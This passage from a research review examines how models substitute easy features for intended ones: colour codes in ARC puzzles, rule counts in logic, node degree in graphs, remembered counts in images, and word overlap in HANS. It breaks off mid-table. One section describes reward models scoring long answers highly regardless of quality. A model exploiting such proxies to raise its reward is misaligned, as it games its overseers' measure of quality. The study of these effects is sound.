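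The substitutes aren't always simple either. For a puzzle about extracting an object from a repeating pattern, o3 wrote a five-step procedure that drops the background cells, finds the shortest repeating stretch in each row, trims the rows to a common width, removes empty rows, and looks for the shortest repeating block from top to bottom. Each step is a routine operation on lists of digits, but the whole procedure takes far longer to state than "copy out one of the objects". So when the first premise of the argument about proxy goals says that models replace a hard feature with an easier one, "easier" can't mean easier to describe.

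The wording of the rules is consistent with models relying less on objects than people do. In the rules they gave with correct answers, people more often used words for objects, such as "shape", "line" and "square", while the models more often used words like "cell", "row" and "value". Beger and colleagues call this analysis preliminary because they chose the word lists by hand.

### Did the digits cause the shortcuts?

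The comparison between text and images bears directly on the first premise. The paper gives the share of each type of rule among right and wrong grids, from which one can calculate how many fitting rules were unintended. These are the figures for o3 at medium reasoning effort:

| What o3 received | Intended rules | Unintended rules | Unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 262 | 136 | 34% |
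| Text, with Python | 275 | 137 | 33% |
| Images | 146 | 28 | 16% |
| Images, with Python | 192 | 89 | 32% |

When o3 saw images and had no tools, its unintended share was about half of what it was on text. With Python, the share rose almost to the text level, probably because o3 used Python to turn the images back into numbers. Beger and colleagues suspect it used computer-vision libraries, which would have that effect. At low effort, the share on images also rose with Python, but only from 13% to 21%.

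This supports the premise, though selection could explain part of the pattern. From images alone, o3 found a fitting rule for only 174 puzzles, compared with 398 from text. If most of those 174 puzzles have an obvious intended idea, that would lower the share of unintended rules. Comparing only the puzzles that o3 solved from both encodings would show whether selection contributed. Classifying rules as intended or unintended is also less certain for images, because o3 can misread a grid and produce a rule that looks like a shortcut.

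Pictures help in other studies when the relevant structure is a shape. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) built grid puzzles based on real-world things, including one where the solver has to recognise a cat and colour its eyes, ears and tail red. They expected such structure to be hard to recover from digits alone, and models did better in these categories of puzzle when they also received pictures. In Banwait's work on ARC-AGI-3, replacing serialised coordinates with an annotated image and a list of relations between objects raised the score on a perception test from 3 to 25 out of 28.

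### Predicting the substitute

The second premise is that a designer can know in advance which easier feature a model will use. This looks partly achievable, because the models kept using the same few substitutes. Beger and colleagues describe bounding boxes, connections between neighbouring cells and paths to the edge of the grid as a general-purpose toolbox that the models used across concepts. The list is still short after adding colour-code order, frequency, size and density. A designer could write each item as a small program and run it on a puzzle's demonstrations to see which ones fit. In the puzzle about "above and below", this would show that the odd colour has the larger code in both demonstrations, a coincidence the designer could remove by renumbering the colours in one of them.

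Some concepts also attracted substitutes much more than others. Averaged over the 16 concepts, 29.8% of the fitting rules on text were unintended. The share was highest for these three:

| Concept | Unintended share, text |
|---|---|
| TopBottom3D (which shape is at the top or bottom of a stack) | 70.6% |
| CleanUp (removing noise or stray marks) | 52.3% |
| HorizontalVertical (the orientation of shapes) | 45.1% |

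Few of the rules for TopBottom3D mentioned depth. TopBottom3D was also one of the concepts on which the models were least accurate, so a designer could have expected trouble there. It had the highest share on images, at 62.5%. Stacking is hard to perceive in either format because a flat grid doesn't contain the hidden part of a shape.

Predicting what a model will do on a particular puzzle is harder. The team ran each model three times on 48 of the text puzzles, without Python. The overall rates hardly changed between runs, but o3 produced the same type of rule in all three runs on only 54.3% of the puzzles, Claude on 54.2% and Gemini on 56.4%.

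How much stability is that? If o3 had drawn its rule types at random on every run, at its overall rates of 59.9% intended, 31.7% unintended and 8.5% incorrect, all three would match with probability

0.599³ + 0.317³ + 0.085³ ≈ 0.25.

The corresponding figure for the other two models is about 0.22. The puzzle therefore considerably influences the type of rule, but chance variation between runs matters too. Some of the variation may also come from disagreements among the people who sorted the rules.

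These figures probably overstate how well a designer could predict the specific substitute, because two runs count as matching if both rules are unintended, even if one relies on colour codes and the other on density. The study doesn't measure how often the same substitute recurs. A designer could use it to forecast that o3 will probably use something other than depth on this puzzle, and that density is a candidate. That is enough to build a test for density, but not to assume density is the only problem.

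### Stated rules and used rules

All of this assumes that a model's stated rule describes how it got its answer. Melanie Mitchell, a co-author of the ConceptARC study, raises a related doubt in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). She says the reasoning a model writes before its answer isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model. The essay also describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on their answers to math questions.

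Beger and colleagues checked whether each text grid matched the rule the model stated with it. The two matched in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude. When the grid is correct, a match is weak evidence that the model used the rule it stated. The intended rule and a shortcut that works on the test grid produce the same output, so a model could have used either one and stated the other.

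Wrong answers are more informative. The paper's percentages also make it possible to calculate how often each type of rule went with a right grid (on text, with Python):

| Model | Right grids with an intended rule | Right grids with an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 264 of 275 (96%) | 76 of 137 (55%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 210 of 221 (95%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 212 of 276 (77%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

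In 61 cases, o3 stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations and then gave a wrong grid. Since almost all of o3's grids matched its stated rules, most of these wrong grids must be what the shortcut produces on the test input. It is hard to see how that would happen so often if o3 were using the intended rule and merely describing it badly. The table also gives an idea of the cost of a shortcut, although harder puzzles probably lead both to more shortcuts and to more errors. (Claude's wrong grids with intended rules include some that were wrong only in their format.)

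The comparison with people is less certain. For about 19% of people's right answers, the rule they gave was missing or too unclear to classify, and nobody recorded rules for their wrong answers. If all the unclassified rules had been unintended or incorrect, the figure for people would be 26% instead of 7%, almost the same as for o3. That assumption is extreme, but the true gap could be much smaller than the reported one.

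The human participants saw only pictures. People who had to solve the puzzles from rows of digits might well start sorting by colour code, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are disputing the common inference that high scores on digit grids show humanlike abstraction, and that this inference fails either way. The objection matters even less for predicting what models do, because if people took the same shortcuts when given digits, that would be further evidence that the representation causes the shortcuts.

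### Replacing the digits with symbols

If models rely on the numerical values of colour codes, they should do worse when the codes are not numbers. Beger and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment with GPT-5.2, on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a punctuation mark or other symbol (for example, 0 became an exclamation mark) and changed nothing else.

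| Puzzles | Run | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 1 | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2 | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2 | 23.5% | 13.5% |

Accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 on ARC-AGI-2, although each puzzle still had the same solution. The paper concludes that GPT-5.2 has overfitted to the digit format through training on ARC puzzles, and may also be using numerical shortcuts. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue that current models' reasoning depends on how well their training covered the relevant knowledge, which leads to new forms of benchmark contamination.

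This experiment can't separate overfitting to a format from reliance on numerical order. A model that had seen thousands of ARC grids in digits might read digits more reliably without sorting colours by their codes. Tokenization could also contribute, since a tokenizer may merge neighbouring symbols in ways it doesn't merge digits.

Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a better test of the numerical shortcut. For example, red could be 7 and blue 3 in half of the demonstrations, and the test grid and its answer would use the same key as one of the demonstrations. But this would also change any rule that names a particular colour, so it would suit only puzzles in which the colours are interchangeable. For other puzzles, the experimenter could apply one shuffle to the whole puzzle and see whether the rule the model states changes. GPT-5.2's stated rules on the symbol grids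 might also have been informative, but the experiment compared only accuracy.

### Newer models

The three models date from 2025, and today's leading models are much more capable. *Quanta* quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI making a similar objection to a critical Apple study of AI reasoning, whose results he attributed to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Two studies from 2026, both with authors from the ConceptARC team, tested newer models on related puzzles. Neither classified stated rules as intended or unintended, so the 27% rate has no direct update, but both measured whether a model that gets one answer right has a rule that works more widely.

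Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models on the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, mostly at low reasoning effort. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, a model had to do five other things with the same rule:

- write it as a Python program
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair that follows it
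- repair a pair that breaks it
- work out a possible input from an output

The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%. Some drop is inevitable when a model has to pass five tests instead of one, so the more telling cases are those in which the model's program was correct but its answer on another test was wrong. Only 21.1% of those wrong answers matched the program's output, so the models mostly did not apply the rule they had correctly written down.

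However, every test ran in a new context window, so the model had to infer the rule from the demonstrations again. The mismatch may therefore be the same run-to-run variation that appeared in the ConceptARC study, and it doesn't show that a model states one rule and uses another within a single answer. Either way, a designer can't assume that a model that finds the correct rule in one run will find it again in the next.

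*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate 1,600 new tasks covering ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Each task has three demonstrations and ten test grids instead of ConceptARC's three, so a shortcut is less likely to get every grid right by luck. The best model tested, the open Qwen3.5-27B, got 86.7% of the grids right on the original ConceptARC and 63.5% on the new tasks. It solved at least one test grid on 93.2% of the new tasks, but all ten on only 23.2%. A partial rule or a shortcut would produce this pattern, but so would occasional slips in applying the correct rule. A model that had the right rule but an independent 5% chance of a slip on each grid would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

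Contamination may explain part of the gap between the old and new puzzles, because ConceptARC has been public since 2023 and the authors judged the new tasks to be no harder. The most difficult concepts stayed much the same. On the original puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B and another recent model, Gemma-4-31B, had some of their lowest accuracy on CleanUp and TopBottom3D, as o3 and Gemini had.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how the models represent the tasks internally. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state after the last demonstration and measured how often two tasks of the same kind were closer together than two of different kinds, where chance would give 50%. In a middle layer, the figure was 73.4% for tasks that share an operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving something, and 64.5% for tasks that share a concept, such as containment. Matching the tasks for colours, sizes and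 other visible properties reduced the first figure only to 71.6%. The models evidently represent something more abstract than digit statistics, though Mondorf and colleagues didn't test whether the models' answers depend on it.

A designer might be able to reduce shortcuts by providing more examples. The team trained a small network called VARC from scratch on the three demonstrations of each new task. It got 17.6% of the test grids right and solved all ten test grids on 2% of the tasks. The team suspected that three examples were too few to rule out partial rules and shortcuts, so they generated 24 examples per task and trained it again. It then got 77.4% of the same test grids right and solved all ten on 58.3% of the tasks, more than any of the large language models in the study, which had seen only three examples per task. However, more examples would help a network even if none of them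 contradicted a shortcut. To measure how much of the gain came from ruling out shortcuts, one could train a second network on the three demonstrations plus 21 examples that fit the shortcuts too, for instance by always giving the odd colour the largest code, and compare the two networks.

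## Counts, lengths and positions as substitutes

Models use frequency rules in grid puzzles, and in logic problems, graphs, photographs and multiple-choice tests they also replace the intended structure with a count, a length or a position. One reason is that a *transformer*, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, needs very little computation to find these properties.

### What attention computes cheaply

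A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token and updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer's first step, called *attention*, every token assigns the tokens in the sequence weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of what those tokens hold. In the second step, a small network processes each token's numbers separately. Tokens therefore receive information from each other only through attention, and always as an average.

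What the average contains depends on the weights. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, describe the possibilities with a small programming language whose commands correspond to the parts of a transformer. The cheapest operations are these:

- Equal weights give a frequency. If three of ten tokens are the letter "a", and each "a" holds a 1 while the others hold a 0, the average is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3.
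- Weights that depend on place give a position. A token that puts all its weight on position 1 reads the first token, whatever it is.
- Weights that depend on similarity give matches. A token that attends to copies of itself can detect that the same word occurs elsewhere.

The digit 1 has a frequency of 0.5 in both "10" and "1100", so a model can't count from frequencies alone. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that without information about position, attention preserves only such ratios. With that information, a network can mark the first token with a 1 and all others with a 0. Equal attention then averages these marks to 1/n for a string of n tokens, and the next step can invert the result, so 0.1 becomes a length of 10. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) describes a similar method for counting the copies of one token. The model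 splits its attention evenly among the c copies, so each gets a weight of 1/c, which the next step has to invert.

This suggests a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on what a network ends up learning, namely how many rounds of attention a property takes. In the palindrome task, length takes one round. The obvious program for mirror symmetry takes three: one to find the length, one in which each letter fetches the letter at the opposite end, and one to check whether any pair differs. (A shorter program might exist, and training might not find either.)

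A transformer needs more layers to follow a longer chain of links. Take the string "baebcabebdea" and the rule "find the previous occurrence of this letter and move to the letter after it". From the final "a", the first hop leads to a "b" and the second to a "c". *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a single layer cannot make even one hop unless the network is very large. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, show that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops. The number of layers grows slowly because once every token has its one-hop answer, the next layer can combine two of these into a two-hop answer, and so on. In line with this, the networks they trained managed up to 4 hops with four layers, 8 with five and 16 with six.

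Written reasoning can substitute for layers, but Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer of moderate size needs at least k written tokens for k hops. Limits on depth therefore matter most for models that answer immediately, including the networks in the next two cases.

### Rule counts in logic problems

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, on simple deduction problems. Each lists facts ("Alice is smart"), rules ("if smart, evil") and a query ("Alice is evil"), and the model has to decide whether the query follows. The adjectives are arbitrary labels, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. The longest proofs take six steps.

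BERT is large enough to perform deduction. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first performs one step, and this version solved every problem of up to ten steps. To find out whether training produces anything similar, they generated problems in two ways. In the *rules-first* method, they drew facts and rules at random and then worked out what followed from them. In the *labels-first* method, they decided which statements were true and then drew facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any problem of this type, so a model that had learned deduction would do well on problems from both.

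| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Training on a mixture of both didn't solve the problem. Accuracy on six-step problems was 95.6% in the mixture but 55.2% in a slightly altered labels-first set, whose problems tended to have more alternative proofs.

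One of the substitutes was the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so a query is more likely to follow when there are more rules. In the rules-first data, the answer was "yes" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. To show that BERT used this correlation, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the data in which "yes" and "no" were equally common at every rule count up to 80. On six-step problems, the model trained on the original data was 95.5% accurate on the original problems and 88.3% on the balanced ones. A model trained on balanced data scored 97.0% and 94.4%. It also did better on six-step labels-first problems, with 68.1% accuracy compared with 57.3% for the model trained on the original data.

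That is still far from deduction, because other statistics remained, such as the number of facts and the average rule length. Balancing all of them quickly becomes impractical because it requires generating too many problems. If a share p of the problems with some property have the answer "yes", the designer has to discard "yes" problems until the two answers are equally common, which leaves a fraction 2(1 − p) of the problems with that property. Keeping the dataset's original size and mix then requires generating at least 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems. Among problems with 15 facts, p is 0.908 and the factor is about 5.5. Restricting these to a narrow range of average rule lengths raises p to 0.975 and the factor to 20. Also fixing the number of rules at 58 raises p to 0.991 and the factor to 55.6.

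The hidden structure was the chain from facts to query, and the models used a mixture of counts and averages instead. The experiment didn't test whether an easier representation of the chain would have removed these substitutes, since balancing changes the data but leaves the chain as hard to follow as before. The first two rows of the table fit the premise that models use substitutes when the target is hard to perceive, because the failures are concentrated in the long proofs. But the model trained on labels-first data was near chance on two-step problems from the other set, so the number of steps can't be the only factor.

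### Node degree in graphs

Graph connectivity provides a clearer test, because researchers can calculate what a network is able to perceive in this task. A *graph* is a set of nodes, some of which are linked. Two nodes are connected if a path of links joins them, and a node's *degree* is its number of links. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to decide whether each pair of nodes in a graph is connected. The input was a table A with a 1 for every two nodes that share a link and for each node paired with itself.

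In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analysed, every node starts with a list of its neighbours. In one layer, a node can attend to all nodes up to two links away, because their lists overlap with its own. Copying their lists extends its reach to three links. In matrix terms, the layer computes powers of the adjacency matrix A up to A³, and an entry of Aᵏ is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most k links apart. Each further layer triples this reach, so L layers reach 3ᴸ links. Ye and colleagues prove that, with non-negative weights, a network of this type can't handle every graph with paths longer than that.

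The network can also ignore the links between particular nodes and use sums over the whole graph, much like attention with equal weights. Each pair of nodes then gets a score that grows with the product of their degrees. In random graphs, nodes with many links are usually connected, so the score is often right.

It is easy to construct cases where it is wrong. Here are two graphs with six nodes each:

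```
1 --- 2      4 --- 5
 \   /        \   /
   3            6

a --- b --- c --- d --- e --- f
```

Suppose a degree rule calls two nodes connected if both have at least two links.

| Query | Degrees | Degree rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 1 connected to 4? | 2 and 2 | yes | no |
| Is a connected to f? | 1 and 1 | no | yes |

Moving the threshold doesn't help, because any rule that favours high degrees ranks the unconnected pair above the connected one.

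The two graphs also show how training examples can favor either path-finding or the degree rule. In the long path, a and f are five links apart, which is too far for a one-layer network to connect them by path-finding, so this example strengthens only the part of the network that uses degrees. In the triangles, path-finding gives the right answer, but the degree part wrongly raises the score for 1 and 4, so training weakens the degree part. Ye and colleagues prove more generally that training favors path-finding if nearly all training graphs are within the network's reach, and strengthens the degree rule if a substantial share contain connected nodes beyond that reach.

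Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each pair of nodes had an 8% chance of being linked. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, they got almost none entirely right, although the longest path in such a chain has nine links, which is the most two layers can handle. They also failed on graphs made of two separate groups of ten nodes, with every node linked to all the others in its group. They then trained the same type of network only on graphs whose shortest paths were all at most nine links long. This network solved the two-chain graphs and also did better on the two-group graphs.

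This strongly supports the first premise of the argument about proxy goals, since 3ᴸ is a measure of difficulty available before training. It also supports the second, because the theory identifies the substitute. However, leaving out the graphs with long paths removes the examples that rewarded the degree rule, without making those paths easier to perceive. Adding layers would be a more direct test, and Ye and colleagues report that this did not help when they trained on unrestricted graphs. By the formula, three layers reach 27 links, more than any path among 20 nodes can have, so the lack of improvement needs an explanation. Part of it may be that training also has to include paths near the limit of the network's reach. One-layer networks trained only on paths of up to two links failed on longer chains that were in principle within their reach.

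*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers predict connectivity almost perfectly on grids but poorly on separate chains. It suggests this is because a network can give each node of a grid something like coordinates and read connectivity from them, but can't do this for separate chains.

### Remembered counts in pictures

Some substitutes come from a model's memory rather than the input. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that accept images on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a chicken with a third leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models had to count the parts. All five were right on every unaltered picture. On the altered ones, average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers were what prior knowledge would suggest. Accuracy on the altered animal legs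 was 2.12%.

Newer models still often give the usual count when a picture has been altered to show a different one. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures, with reasoning switched off. The models' accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The usual count made up 77% of the errors. Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 gave the expected answer on 84.5% of altered counting pictures and the correct one on 15.1%. The tests differ too much for these figures to show a trend over time.

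The models do seem to perceive the count. Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the models' vision components, and it reached 95.26% on leg counting. The count can therefore be extracted at an early stage, but the models fail to use it, as with the letter counts that late layers suppressed. This fits poorly with the simplest form of the first premise, because the substitute appears even when the target feature isn't especially hard to perceive. The models may use the substitute just because recalling that chickens have two legs is easier than perceiving the count.

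Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to make models rely on the picture:

| Change | Models tested | Accuracy gain on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warn that counts may be unrealistic | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increase the attention to the parts to count | 14 | 3.3 points |

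Vo and colleagues got a larger effect by removing the background, which raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%. The share of usual answers fell by about 41 points, about twice as much as accuracy rose, so when removing this cue for the shortcut changed the usual answer, the new answer was also wrong about half the time. Removing the background both makes the parts easier to isolate and makes the familiar scene harder to recognise.

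Whether an edit removed or added parts made a bigger difference than any of the remedies in the table. The models in Alzahrani and colleagues' study gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time when an editor had removed a part, such as one of four legs, and 22% to 36% of the time when the editor had added parts. Tests with missing parts are therefore more likely to expose this shortcut.

### Length as a stand-in for quality

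A *reward model* is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. An answer's quality is hard to perceive, but its length is one of the easiest things for a transformer to compute. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes how reward models often give long answers high scores regardless of how helpful they are. It lists several other features that some reward models favour, including the number of paragraphs and exclamation marks, and measures each with a simple count.

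*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between answer length and score in reward models whose training was meant to prevent length bias. The correlation alone doesn't prove bias, because longer answers may be better on average.

Correcting for length can also be misleading. Suppose a correction produces these scores for two answers to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Length in words | Corrected score |
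|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 |
| A | 200 | 2.0 |
| B | 300 | 0.5 |
| B | 400 | 1.5 |

Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is zero. But for each prompt, the longer answer scores one point higher, and a system that picks the best answer to a prompt compares only answers to that prompt.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found a gap of this kind in practice. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, one correction reduced the overall correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation became stronger on three of four reward models, now in favour of short answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this within-prompt correlation became stronger on all four, in favour of long answers. A second method brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero on all five reward models it was applied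 to, and improved answer selection for four of them.

Both methods change the score without making quality easier to perceive. They therefore don't test whether a reward model would rely less on length if quality were easier to judge, for instance with a reference answer for comparison.

### Answers that are always in the same place

In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, models find the answer to a question in a passage. The answer is in the first sentence for 28,263 of the 87,599 training questions. *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) reports that BERT, when trained on only these questions, did much worse when answers could be anywhere in the passage. The intended structure is the relation between the question and the passage, but a model can find every training answer while ignoring most of the passage. Shuffling the sentences of the training passages recovered most of the lost performance.

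Shuffling makes the shortcut less predictive. The study also tested XLNet, which represents the distances between tokens instead of their absolute positions. This reduced the bias somewhat, presumably by making the shortcut less available. Neither change makes the relation between question and passage easier to perceive.

Suppose a model can work out the answers to a share q of the questions on a multiple-choice test and picks option A for the rest. It scores 100% if the correct answer is always A and q if it is always B. The gap is 1 − q, which is 40 percentage points when q is 0.6 and 5 when q is 0.95. Under these assumptions, position bias is large when the answers are hard to find and small when they are easy.

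The evidence only partly fits this. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered the options, and suggested that the effect arises when a model is uncertain between its top two or three choices. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Tamba, who tried every order of the options on four commercial models and could detect a bias only where their accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. The calculation predicts the upper limit but not the lower one, since models should guess most often on the hardest questions.

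Recent models are often robust to reordering on easy questions. In *Maya a1* (2026), Gemma 4 31B had an average accuracy of at least 96.6% on three sets of items, and it changed its answer under reordering on 0% to 2.4% of them. A classifier called Laya changed 31.7% of its answers on one of those sets.

Letting a model reason is probably the closest thing to making the answer easier to find. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt considerably reduced position bias for almost all models, and larger models had less of it to begin with. *GYROval* (2026) concludes that step-by-step reasoning fails to eliminate the bias. Both findings can hold if reasoning reduces the models' reliance on position without removing it. Averaging a model's answers over different orders also consistently reduces the bias, according to *Hearing the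 Order* (2025). This cancels out the preference for a position but doesn't help the model find the answer.

Researchers also disagree about whether the substitute is an option's position in the list or its letter, and there is some evidence for each. *GYROval* cites a study in which 43 models favoured "A" even when the order of the options was random. A designer who wants to anticipate the bias can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the letter by shuffling the options if the first one is always labelled "A".

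### The first auxiliary verb

To turn "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" into a question, English speakers move "will" to the front. Two rules produce this result. The *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary verb (such as "can", "will" or "does") in the sentence. The correct rule, the *hierarchical rule*, moves the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark". The hierarchical rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the linear rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

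A transformer can apply the linear rule by matching auxiliaries and choosing the first by position. To apply the hierarchical rule, it must work out which words belong to the clause about the dog. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), all the training questions fit both rules, and the final test uses sentences like the one about the swimming dog. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) ran this experiment on transformers trained from scratch. They overwhelmingly moved the first auxiliary, and began the question with the correct word in a median of 0.03% of cases. The networks received each sentence as a plain sequence of words, so the result doesn't show whether they would still have used the linear rule if the input had marked the clauses.

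More natural training data made the behaviour harder to predict in *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), which used speech addressed to children by adults. Training transformers to predict the next word before they learned to form questions made them less likely to follow the hierarchical rule, but it made an older type of network modestly more likely to do so. Which rule the models followed also depended heavily on which two auxiliaries the sentence contained. For some pairs, the models usually began the question with an auxiliary that wasn't in the sentence, which neither rule would produce.

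## Word overlap, sentence patterns and plausibility as substitutes for grammar

The networks in the previous experiments used word order instead of grammar to form questions. A model that has to judge what a sentence means can often ignore even word order, because knowing which words occur is enough to get most answers right.

### Does one sentence imply another?

In *natural language inference*, a model predicts whether one sentence implies another ("entailment"), rules it out ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). "The lawyer followed the judge" doesn't imply "The judge followed the lawyer", although both use the same words. To get this right, a model has to work out who followed whom.

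*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) predicted that models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, would use three heuristics instead of grammar to judge whether one sentence entails another. The lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a sentence entails any sentence made from its words. The subsequence heuristic is a special case in which those words form an unbroken string in the original sentence. The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic in which that string is also a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

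| Heuristic | The model answers "entailment" if the second sentence | Where this goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | uses only words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

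The prediction rested partly on what a model can easily detect in its input. A transformer, for instance, can easily find shared words because attention works by matching. The prediction also rested on the training data, MNLI, where 2,158 pairs fit the overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it, so about 90% of the overlapping pairs have the label "entailment". The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the heuristic. A model could handle 133 of them by answering "contradiction" whenever the first sentence contains a negation and the second doesn't ("I don't care" → "I care"). That leaves 128 exceptions, about 6% of the remaining overlapping pairs. A model that got all 261 wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on the training set.

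To check the prediction, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS. They wrote 30 sentence templates, ten per heuristic, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. Half the templates give pairs where the heuristic is right, and the other half give distinguishing cases. The test counts "neutral" and "contradiction" as one answer, so guessing scores 50%. They chose the vocabulary so that every noun could plausibly do or undergo every action. This excludes pairs like "The student read the book" → "The book read the student", which a model could reject just because books don't read.

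Four models of the time did well on ordinary MNLI pairs but almost always answered "entailment" on HANS. Where that answer was wrong, most of their scores were below 10%. BERT did somewhat better than the others on the word-overlap pairs. It was right on 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" → "The actor saw the doctor", but on 0% of pairs that swap subject and object, as in the lawyer and judge example.

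One of the four models, SPINN, received each sentence with its grammatical tree. It did better on the subsequence cases than the three models that received only the words, and it beat two of them on the constituent cases. We would expect this from the first premise of the argument about proxy goals if the tree makes the structure easier to perceive. But SPINN also had a different architecture, and it still failed most of the distinguishing cases.

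Adding 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training data largely solved the problem, except for a model that can't represent word order. But this sometimes introduced a new shortcut. In one run, the added examples included passive sentences that don't imply the second sentence but left out ones that do ("The lawyer was advised by the actor" implies "The actor advised the lawyer"). BERT then got 0% of the omitted kind right, probably because it had learned that a passive first sentence means "no entailment".

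### Information that BERT had and didn't use

The results for BERT were puzzling because its representations seem to encode who did what to whom. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) point out in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that probes had recovered this information with over 90% accuracy. They ask why a model would use a weak feature when a stronger one is available and fits the training data better.

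BERT first learned from a large amount of general text and then underwent *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on one task, in this case MNLI. Fine-tuning could have erased the information about roles, but McCoy and colleagues think this unlikely because MNLI is much smaller than the earlier training data. Later work by Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, supports their view. They probed BERT after fine-tuning on datasets of increasing size and found that the heuristics developed only during fine-tuning, with layers near the output contributing most. The model still held information relevant to the task while it relied on shortcuts. The letter counts that late layers suppress are a similar case.

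High probe accuracy doesn't mean the roles were easy to extract, as the random tags in ELMo showed. Lovering and colleagues propose that a model's choice depends on how easily it can extract the target feature compared with the shortcut, and on how many training examples contradict the shortcut.

### From BERT to GPT-4

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested larger models on pairs from HANS without fine-tuning them for the task. Their test collection, Shortcut Suite, also contains ordinary MNLI pairs with distracting changes. One change adds a true but irrelevant negation, such as "and green is not red", to the second sentence without changing the right answer.

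These are some of the scores from prompts with no worked examples. The three middle columns give accuracy on pairs where the heuristic is wrong.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Added negation |
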